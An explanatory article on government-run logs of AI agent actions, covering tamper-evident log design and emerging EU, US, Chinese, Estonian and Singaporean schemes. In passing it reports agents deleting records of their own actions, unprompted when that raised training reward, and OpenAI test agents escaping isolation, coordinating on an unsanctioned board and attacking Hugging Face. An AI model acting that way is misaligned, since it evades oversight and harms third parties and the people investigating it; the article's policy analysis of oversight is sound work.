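# Government-run logs of AI agent activity: enforcement, surveillance and national sovereignty

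## What is a government-run log of AI agent activity?

A government-run log of AI agent activity is a time-ordered record of what AI agents did. A state body either keeps the log itself or has an operator keep it under a regulator's supervision. AI agents now buy goods, send email, change files and fill in forms for people and companies, and the companies that run them usually keep some record of these actions. As of December 2026, no government appears to run a comprehensive log of them, though some keep or plan narrower records. Whether a government should run one depends partly on the value of good evidence and partly on the power the log would give the state. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* that if agents act for people in enough of their activities, information about the agents may amount to information about the people.

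### Agents, principals, logs and registries

An AI agent, for this purpose, is an AI system that takes actions for a person or organisation. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system that plans and books a holiday for its user has much more of it than an image classifier, which only makes predictions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines agents more broadly, as any software or hardware system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. This includes drones, robots and the copies that an agent makes of itself. A logging law that used the broader definition would produce a much larger log.

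The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. Usually a company, called the deployer, operates the agent and offers it to users. The deployer can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas a shop or bank can see only its own dealings with the agent.

An activity log is a time-ordered record of what an agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the fullest version, which holds every input and output of the agent and of each of its components, along with timestamps, user and session identifiers, location data and the identity of the model. Most logs record less. A deployer might log only actions above some threshold of significance, or only summaries.

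An agent registry is a list of agents or their providers. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), which compares five registry designs, an entry in the simpler ones typically contains a name, an endpoint (the network address where other software can reach the agent) and some basic capabilities. The European Union's register of high-risk AI systems is similar. As Blycha and colleagues note, it records that a system exists and who provides it, but doesn't link the entry to the system's later conduct.

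An official can learn from a registry which agents may act, but needs a log to learn what they did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. An auditor who has only the agent's configuration can establish that the agent is able to email anyone, but not whether the firm's claim held in March, because a configuration does not record which emails were sent. Officials also need the registry to use the log, since an entry about agent 4471 is of little use until someone can connect that number to a person responsible for the agent.

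### One purchase

Take Ruth, who uses the antidepressant sertraline. She has instructed her agent to reorder it each month and to spend no more than $25. The agent places an order with Hillside Pharmacy, and the log entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 09:14 |
| Agent identifier | agent-4471 |
| Principal | Ruth Keller |
| Counterparty | Hillside Pharmacy |
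| Action | Buy sertraline 50 mg, 30 tablets |
| Authority | Ruth's signed instruction of 1 November: reorder monthly, at most $25 |
| Amount | $18.40 |

Ruth and her pharmacy are invented, but the transaction is close to current practice. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot programme in the state in which Doctronic's autonomous agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including depression. Amazon's health agent helps patients manage renewals with Amazon's pharmacy or another one, and sends the request to their medical provider.

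Authority is the field that a simple log is most likely to lack. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a log that records only that an act occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it. Such a log cannot establish whether the authority behind the act was still valid at the time. Some recorded approvals are also stronger evidence than others. In Zhao's email example, one log entry cites a permission that a separate server issued for that exact recipient and attachment, and an auditor can check it there. Another entry cites only a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's specification for payments by agents, has a Checkout Mandate covering what the agent buys and a linked Payment Mandate covering the payment. The parties can use both as evidence in a dispute. Ruth's signed instruction serves the same purpose here.

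The table also mixes content and metadata. Content is the substance of what passed between the parties, such as the drug and dose, the wording of Ruth's instruction, and any messages in which she told the agent how she was feeling. Metadata is information about the exchange, such as its time, the parties and the amount. The distinction is not firm, because metadata can reveal much of the same information as content. The name "Hillside Pharmacy" reveals little about Ruth's health, but if the counterparty were a cancer clinic, the metadata would reveal most of what the content does.

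### Who holds the record

A state can get at Ruth's entry in several ways, and four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

Under access on request, the deployer keeps the log and the state may ask for it, with a warrant, court order or other legal demand if necessary. Officials learn nothing about Ruth's order until they have a reason to ask. How much they learn then depends on the terms of access, which Chan and colleagues divide into the number of records and the level of detail. Officials might get all the records, only those that match an approved search, or particular records for which they have given a compelling reason. The detail can range from aggregate statistics to records without names to records that identify people. A law that lets an official fetch Ruth's entry by name after showing cause gives the state much less access than one that lets the official browse every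 pharmacy order in the country, although the company holds the log in both cases.

Under event reporting, the deployer also keeps the log but must report certain events, such as accidents, to the state. If the agent had ordered ten times Ruth's dose, the deployer might have to file a report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that such reports could include redacted logs, or only the parts that are relevant to the incident and do not reveal user information. The state receives no record of an ordinary order. The weakness is that the deployer usually decides first whether something counts as an event.

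Under central collection, a regulator or its contractor holds all the records. It receives Ruth's entry along with everyone else's, before anyone suspects anything. The state doesn't have to operate the log itself. Blycha and colleagues explain that a government can either operate and fund a registry or set standards and accredit an independent operator. The same options exist for a log, and both count as government-run because the regulator's mandate governs the operator in either case.

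A public log is one that the state runs and anyone can read. If its entries were complete, Ruth's employer and insurer could look up her prescription. A public log therefore makes sense only if its entries conceal most of what they record. The usual tool for concealing information in a log also makes the log hard to tamper with.

### How an append-only log works

A log is append-only if nobody can delete or alter an earlier entry without leaving evidence that others can find. These logs rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input into 64 characters. If someone changes $18.40 to $18.41 in Ruth's entry, its hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second entry with the same hash.

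The simplest design is a hash chain. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. However, *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) explains that the chain still verifies if the newest entries are missing, because every remaining link is intact.

Many large logs use a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates with which websites prove their identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, note that the same mechanism could log any kind of binary data. Suppose that an agent log has seven entries and that Ruth's order is number 4:

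```
                root
              /      \
         H1234        H567
         /   \        /   \
      H12    H34    H56    H7
      / \    / \    / \
    H1  H2 H3  H4 H5  H6
```

1. The operator hashes each entry, which gives H1 to H7.
2. The operator joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that H3 and H4 produce H34, then repeats this one level up. H7 has no neighbour at the bottom, so it waits and joins H56. The process ends with a single hash, the root, which depends on every entry below it.
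3. The operator signs the root with a private key and publishes it with the number of entries. The signature commits the operator to that exact list.
4. When the log grows, the operator proves that the new version extends the old one.

To see how the last step works, suppose an auditor saved the signed root, H1234, when the log had four entries. The log now has seven entries and a new root, and the operator sends the auditor one extra hash, H567. The auditor joins it to the saved H1234, hashes the pair and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had removed or edited Ruth's order, the real H1234 would have changed. To pass the check, the operator would then need a different value to send that still produced the new root when joined to the old H1234 and hashed, and no known method can find one.

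A similar proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Ruth's deployer, which has her entry, calculates H4 and asks the operator for H3, H12 and H567. From these it can calculate the root and check that it matches, without seeing anyone else's order. The proofs stay small because doubling the number of entries adds only about one hash. *Right to History* (2026), which applies this kind of log to agent actions, cites a proof size of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events.

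An append-only log rules out silent deletion only if someone other than the operator has kept an old root. A government that held the only copies could rebuild the whole tree without Ruth's order and sign it again. It could also show one version to a court and another to a newspaper. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own system. The usual solution is to have witnesses, independent parties that check and countersign the root.

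The tree does not show that every event reached the log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that "a line never written leaves no gap in a chain". It also reports that agents have deleted records of their own actions when asked to, and have done so unprompted when it raised their reward in training, and that ordinary logging software loses records by accident. Zhao cites an experiment that put 28 omissions and fabrications into the log kept by an agent's own operating software. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the software caught all 28. For Ruth's order, the outside record might be the pharmacy's sales ledger or her card statement. A state that takes over the log still has this problem, because records can go missing before they reach it.

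The tree also doesn't show that an entry is true. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, make the same point about signatures. A valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether its claims are right. If the deployer writes $18.40 when the pharmacy charged $184, the log will preserve the wrong amount.

### When entries hold only hashes

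A log can also store fingerprints, called hashes, in place of readable entries. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) keeps the agent's identifier, the model, the time and the tool readable, and hashes only the arguments, which are the details the agent passed to the tool. In Ruth's case, the drug, the pharmacy and the price would be hashed, but officials could still see that agent-4471 used a purchasing tool at 09:14. With a registry, they could probably work out whose agent it was.

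A stricter design hashes the entire entry, so officials hold only a 64-character string and know roughly when it arrived. If a dispute comes up, Ruth or her deployer produces the original, and anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the string.

Hashing alone does little to keep short, predictable data private, because such data is easy to guess. A pharmacy sells a few thousand products, and an official could hash the name of each one and look for a match. Mixing a long random number into the data before hashing it makes guessing hopeless for anyone without the number, so whoever keeps the number controls who can check the entry.

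| Arrangement | What officials see of a readable entry | What they see if they receive only a hash of the whole entry |
|---|---|---|
| Access on request | Nothing until they make a demand, then up to all seven fields | A fingerprint with which to test what the deployer later hands over |
| Event reporting | Nothing unless the order triggers a report, then the reported fields | A fingerprint of the reported entry |
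| Central collection | All seven fields, for every order | That an entry exists and when it arrived |
| Public log | All seven fields, as does everyone else | That an entry exists and when it arrived, as does everyone else |

Hashing the whole entry conceals its contents, but it also prevents officials from searching them. A regulator who wants to find every agent that ordered the wrong dose last week must go back to the deployers for the original records. Central collection then works much like access on request, except that a deployer can no longer rewrite a submitted entry without detection.

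How far a state should go towards holding readable entries itself depends on who could misuse the record at home, by reading too much of it or by leaving things out, and on what happens abroad. If Hillside Pharmacy is in another country, and that country's own log shows that agent-4471 ordered something else, which country's record counts?

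## Which governments keep or plan such records?

The European Union has a law on logs, but its duties do not apply until December 2027. The United States has a bill, China and Estonia have announced plans, and Singapore is testing a register of the agents its officials use. Most of these schemes would give the state a central list of agents or their providers. In some cases, companies would keep the records of what agents did, and in others the government has not announced who would keep them.

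### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only binding law among the five schemes. It has no separate category for agents, but its logging rules cover agents that count as high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits, as well as AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Ruth's agent, which only reorders a drug that a doctor has prescribed, probably isn't covered. An agent like Doctronic's, which renews the prescription itself, might count as a medical device and therefore as high-risk. Article 2 of the amended text, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

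Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but only events relevant to spotting risks and major modifications or to monitoring how the system operates. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems have a good deal of discretion, so a log could satisfy Article 12 without the authority field, which would show who had permitted an action. Article 12 doesn't require an append-only log either.

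Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they each control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a dispute. If Zhao's auditor arrived in December to check whether a person had approved an agent's emails in March, the firm might already have lawfully deleted the entries.

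Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, a competent authority, usually a national regulator, can get access to the logs a provider controls by sending it a request with reasons. The article does not require a court order. It binds only the provider, so if a bank runs a high-risk agent on its own servers, the provider may control no logs, and the authority has to rely on the bank's general duty to cooperate under Article 26. Providers must also tell the authorities about serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, without waiting for a request.

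The central part of the EU's scheme is a database that the European Commission maintains under Articles 49 and 71 of the Act. Providers register most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list there before selling them, and public bodies register their use of such systems. Anyone can read most of the database, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

None of the AI Act's logging duties applies yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a company can run a hiring agent in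 the EU without keeping the logs that the Act describes, although other laws may require records.

The Omnibus also affected the registry. Some providers work in a high-risk area but judge that their system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed to stop registering these systems, according to the law firm Cooley. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, reports that the duty to register them survived, with simpler information requirements. A provider that classifies its own agent as low-risk avoids the logging duties, and the database entry may be the only sign to a regulator that it has done so. The Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, so that office may make more of the requests for logs.

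### The American bill

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The bill is mainly meant to promote competition. It would give people the right to have an agent of their choice act for them on large online platforms, and would stop the platforms from favouring their own agents. The U.S. Senate's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the country. Hillside Pharmacy is much too small to qualify, but the bill would cover the purchase if Ruth's agent bought the sertraline through a shopping site above that threshold.

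The registry would be at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes it as a registry for trusted AI agents, but the draft requires providers to register before their agents can use a platform's interface. The FTC may let providers register by vouching for themselves, after which the FTC or an approved certification body has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC could deregister a provider that breached its duties, and platforms could then turn away that provider's agents. The power to deregister providers would also be open to political misuse.

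The draft defines providers to include people who operate an agent only for themselves. If Ruth ran a free, open-source agent on her laptop and connected it to a large platform, she would have to register with the FTC. The list of providers would therefore include private individuals as well as companies, probably the more technically capable or privacy-conscious individuals.

Under the draft law, the agent would have to "maintain real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and show them to the user on request, except for any the user had told it to delete. The FTC would not hold these records, but it could demand them in an investigation under its ordinary enforcement powers. Providers would have good reason to comply, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

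The right to delete is the draft's most unusual feature. It protects Ruth well, because no official can demand a record that no longer exists. It would also let a user whose agent had been filing false refund claims order the records deleted before anyone asked for them. The provider might benefit even more than these users. It could ask every new user to approve automatic deletion after a week. The draft does not let users waive the agent's duties, but the exception for deleted records is part of the duty itself, and the clause does not clearly rule out such a standing instruction. The provider could then have very little evidence of its own agents' mistakes, with its users' consent.

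The introduced bill may not include this right. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the duty in S. 5051 as maintaining "real-time auditable records" and does not mention deletion. This is weak evidence, since a short summary could easily omit an exception. The firm's account otherwise matches the draft on registration, deregistration and the agent's other duties. Warner, the only sponsor on the official record, introduced the bill, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee the same day.

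Under the draft, platforms would send the FTC some information without a request. A platform that refused an agent on security or privacy grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the public could read the report with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. Platforms would also report suspected violations of their security standards. This event reporting has an advantage over the usual kind because the party that reports the problem isn't the one that caused it. But a platform that competes with the agent's provider may be too ready to report.

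The bill would also give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to find or write open standards for several aspects of delegation, including auditable records of what agents did. If every provider kept its records in the same form, an investigator could compare different agents' records far more easily, even without a central log.

When he introduced the bill, Warner cited an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, and on the day the bill was introduced OpenAI reported that its own agents were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board,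 and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. Investigators would want a full log of such an incident, but the bill's duty to keep records applies to agents that consumers authorise to act for them on large platforms, and OpenAI was testing these agents internally. Another bill in Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closer to covering such an incident, since it would set up a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modelled on the one in aviation.

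### The Chinese and Estonian plans

China has gone further than the other governments in putting the traceability of agents' behaviour into official policy. On 8 May 2026 its internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Two items concern records, and the key sentence in each begins with "explore" in the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

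Item 4 calls on officials to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms", which would manage agents' digital identities, let people search for agents and list what each agent can do. People could also inquire about an agent's developer, deployment and compliance certificates. Item 7 calls for exploring "the use of blockchain and related technologies" to create "verifiable and traceable mechanisms for agent behavior in key application scenarios".

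A blockchain is an append-only log copied among several parties so that none of them can alter it unnoticed. It gives little protection against the state if state bodies hold every copy. Item 7 does not specify who would hold the copies, or whether the entries would be readable or only hashes. The result could be central collection of everything an agent does in a field such as banking, or a set of hashes that officials use to check companies' own logs.

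Item 11 gives some idea of where records might become compulsory. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators would decide what agents may do and use filing requirements, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk areas, such as entertainment and office work, they would rely on companies' self-assessments, information reporting and platforms' own rules. Geopolitechs expects agents in finance, medicine and government approvals to face much stricter filing and auditing than office assistants. That seems a fair reading, although item 11 does not name the sensitive sectors. An agent that buys prescription drugs could plausibly fall into either category.

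The Opinions' provisions on agent records do not appear to be enforceable, although some secondary accounts say the Opinions became enforceable in July 2026. Neither item 4 nor item 7 contains a date, a penalty or a duty that a company could breach, and an instruction to explore something would be hard to enforce. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) treats the document as implementation guidelines. Binding duties are more likely to come from later legislation or sector-specific rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster progress on AI legislation in its 2026 work plan, as China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes.

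If China builds such a log, it could cover a lot of ordinary life. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official cites a national target for 2027 of more than 70 percent adoption of agents, new kinds of smart devices and similar products. The official lists leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents as the risks the policy should address. A readable central log would help with unauthorised actions and loss of control, but it would create a new place for private data to leak from.

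On 17 June 2026 an advisory board to Estonia's Prime Minister, Kristen Michal, agreed that the country should create digital identities for agents, called AI ID codes, and Michal backed the proposal. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the codes should let people delegate to an assistant without giving it access to all of their rights, services and data. An agent might have permission only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a financial limit. Ruth's $25 limit could then be part of her agent's official identity, and a pharmacy could check it before accepting the order.

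The announcement contains little about records beyond the aim that agents should act in a way that is "both verifiable and auditable". Michal cited the country's digital signatures and X-Road, the system Estonian institutions use to exchange data, as reasons people trust the digital state. The agent scheme may build on them, but the government did not announce who would hold the audit records, for how long, or who could read them. It also gave no date for a law or a launch.

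An identity scheme can produce an activity log even if nobody set out to build one. If the pharmacy checks the agent's code with a government server, the query shows that agent-4471 was dealing with Hillside Pharmacy at 09:14. If the server keeps those queries, it holds the metadata of every transaction in which someone checks a code. Alternatively, the state could sign the agent's permissions once and the pharmacy could verify the signature on its own computer, so the state would learn nothing about the order. This makes revocation harder, because the pharmacy also needs to know that Ruth hasn't withdrawn the permission since the state signed it. She could publish withdrawals in a list that every shop downloads, but the list would always be slightly out of date.

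### Singapore's register of its own agents

Singapore may be the closest to holding a record of agents' actions, though the agents are the government's own. Its Government Technology Agency, GovTech, is developing Desk, a platform where public officers can use AI assistants and agents. GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, wants Desk to include "a registry to provide better visibility and security", according to remarks reproduced on the agency's website.

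Accounts differ on whether Singapore's registry of AI agents also records what the agents do. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) describes a safeguard that tracks both the owners and the activities of agents, which would make it partly an activity log. According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, gave Parliament a narrower description on 4 November, saying that the registry helps agencies keep track of the agents they deploy and the officers responsible for them. GovTech's wording fits either description.

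Whichever is right, the government needs no new legal power, because it deploys the agents and can already see everything they do. It would mainly be watching its own staff, but citizens could also appear in the record. The public sector has experimented with agents that help with licence applications and paperwork for social aid, and a full log of such an agent would contain the applicant's details. GovTech has piloted the platform, according to its *Five Themes Shaping the Next Decade of Tech* (2026). It had planned a wider roll-out for later in 2026, but in November Lau still described the registry as under development.

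Singapore has not decided whether it wants a registry for everyone else's agents. Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, proposed a national one where different parties could verify an agent's identity and mandate. Lau supported the aims but committed only to assess whether such a registry "may eventually be needed". Meanwhile, another agency is working with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies to see whether the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, could also identify agents. Using it that way would put identity data into infrastructure that no single government controls.

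Finance is further along. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, is working with banks and AI firms on a system called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. AsiaOne reports that the system would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and keep auditable records of what the agent did. The report does not specify who would keep them. On 19 November MAS also announced a Know Your Agent protocol, a standard way for a customer's agent to identify itself to a bank. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS to develop ‘Know Your Agent’ protocol for customer agents* that the protocol will cover who the agent is, whom it represents, its authority, its mandate and what assurance there is that it is reliable. The information goes to the bank, which uses it to decide what the agent may do. MAS supervises the banks and could presumably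 ask to see it.

The protocol would fix a basic problem with existing records. The head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned that some people give agents their financial account logins. When an agent signs in with its user's password, the bank's log shows that the user made the payment, so a government with access to the log could not tell from it that an agent was involved.

Across the five, the plans for identity data are much more definite than the plans for action records:

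| Scheme | Who holds identity data | Who holds action records | Who can read the action records | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | European Commission, in a mostly public database of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, for at least six months | The company; regulators on a reasoned request | Law in force; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
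| US: AI AGENT Act | FTC, which registers providers, including people who run their own agents | Providers, unless the user orders deletion (June draft) | The user; the FTC in an investigation | Bill, referred to a Senate committee in July 2026 |
| China: Implementation Opinions | Registration platforms, operator not specified | Not specified; officials are to explore blockchain records in key settings | Not specified | Policy guidelines of May 2026 |
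| Estonia: AI ID codes | Not specified; the state would create the identities | Not specified | Not specified; the aim is "auditable" | Announced in June 2026, under development |
| Singapore: public officers' agents | GovTech's registry | The government, if the registry covers activities | Government agencies | Piloted, under development |
| Singapore: agents in finance | Banks, through the Know Your Agent protocol | Not specified | Not specified | Under development |

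## What could a government-run log do that a company's own log cannot?

The EU and American schemes would leave the record of an agent's actions with a company, and there are five main objections to this. The company might fail to keep the record, or might later delete it or go bankrupt. It would hold the evidence in any investigation of itself, and it sees only its own part of a chain of events. It also answers to its owners, whereas a public body answers to courts and voters. A government may be able to solve these problems without holding the log, by requiring companies to keep good records and giving officials a right to demand them. The case for a state-run log therefore depends on what it would add to those rules.

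Few of the people who want better records of agents' actions have asked for the state to hold them. CEPS's *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), an article from a Brussels think tank, calls on the EU to build an identity system for agents and mechanisms to record and verify what they do. CEPS argues that rules about agents' conduct are unreliable without this infrastructure, because nobody can attribute an action to anyone. It does not specify who would hold the records. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt also wants new "technical and legal infrastructure", and points to logging and wider access for outside auditors, which would leave the records with whoever holds them now.

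Chan and colleagues, on whose earlier paper Kolt draws, are more cautious. They mention that a regulator may require a deployer to record everything an agent does in a high-risk setting. But in their scheme deployers and the services that agents use keep the logs, and they do not advocate adopting it immediately. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support standards and work with developers to understand how agents behave. The case for state custody therefore rests mostly on these writers' reasons for wanting better records, but it goes further than they do.

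### Compulsion

A company that expects to be embarrassed by its records has little reason to keep them, so a voluntary scheme would tend to attract the companies that need it least. Only a state can fine a company that never agreed to take part. Private parties have some leverage. Chan and colleagues point out that a bank could turn away agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. But an agent could get around this by using the bank's website as a person would, and the bank has no leverage over agents that don't need its services.

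This is a good argument for a legal duty to keep a log, but not for state custody of it, because a government can fine a company for failing to keep a log as easily as for failing to send one in. Central collection does help the government notice the failure sooner. If Ruth's deployer has to send its entries every day, the regulator knows within a day that they have stopped, whereas if the deployer only has to keep them, the regulator may not find out until it asks about Ruth's order a year later.

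The regulator doesn't need readable entries for this, though. The deployer could send only the root of its log and the number of entries each day. A year of these roots would be about 23 kilobytes per company. If the deployer never logged an order, neither arrangement would reveal the omission.

A government would also find it hardest to compel logging by the people it most wants to reach. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware has no deployer, and Chan and colleagues warn that a malicious person could build an agent this way to avoid detection. That person would not send entries to a state log either, so officials would have to rely on the records of the shops, banks and cloud companies that the agent used.

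### Independence

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the independence argument, because OpenAI held most of the evidence about its own agents. Hugging Face investigated from its side and published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, but OpenAI had the transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company reconstructed the activity itself and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

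METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the limits OpenAI set on that outside analysis. The work covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and a period OpenAI had defined, from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. Three investigators spent six days at the company. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the engagement.

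For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196, bringing the total to about 1,300 after overlaps. METR expanded and revised its report significantly as more data came in. There is no sign of bad faith, and METR praised OpenAI's openness. But if the work had ended after a single two-day visit, as originally planned, it would have relied on less than a quarter of those transcripts, all chosen by the company under investigation.

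METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't depend on companies to invite it back.

Such a right would fix most of these problems without a state-held log. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, imposed by law when an incident is severe enough. The aircraft carries the recorder, and the board's investigators take it after a crash rather than keeping a running log of every flight.

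METR had to accept OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, although it noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. OpenAI also copied the main set of agent messages on 20 July, after the agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. If another organisation had received a copy of each entry as the system recorded it, investigators could have checked whether the company or its agents had later changed anything. A regulator could hold that copy, but so could an auditor or another company. For a government's own agent, such as one that assesses benefit claims, a holder outside the state would be better.

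Even a perfect log would not have been enough to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run the models involved. OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident, so METR could not run it.

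### What evaluators inside the companies may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside the companies for longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

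A company with the right to redact a report can withhold much of the evidence, even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them. It could also disagree with Anthropic, as it did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted there that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public therefore cannot check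 much of the evidence for METR's conclusions, although Anthropic did not control what METR concluded.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

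NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily.

With a government-run log, the law would determine what stays secret, and the people who had seen the full evidence could act on it. METR can publish a criticism of Anthropic, but it can't fine the company or order it to change anything. A government-run log would not necessarily make more of the evidence public, because regulators also protect trade secrets.

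### Legitimacy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot send its regulator away. But bank supervisors use their legal powers to inspect books that the bank itself keeps, which shows that a government can have authority over records without keeping them.

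*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) explains that a log alone doesn't make anyone accountable. Accountability also requires a forum that can use the log as evidence to question those responsible, judge what they did and require them to correct it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, technical documents and other public sources on agent systems. Records for monitoring what an agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, ways to recover from a wrong action in two, and a way for people to challenge an action in one. These numbers don't measure how common such controls are, because Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of technical detail and companies may have controls that they don't publish. But the numbers do suggest that a government could build a complete log of Ruth's orders and still leave her with no way to get a wrong one corrected. A court or an ombudsman could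 give her a way to do so, using her deployer's records.

The legitimacy argument is stronger if it is about privacy. An activity log can reveal so much about people that a private company arguably shouldn't control it, whereas constitutional limits and elections at least constrain a public body. But the deployer will see Ruth's order anyway, because it runs the agent. A state log would create a second copy of the order, and the deployer would still have the first unless the law also required it to delete that copy.

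### Continuity

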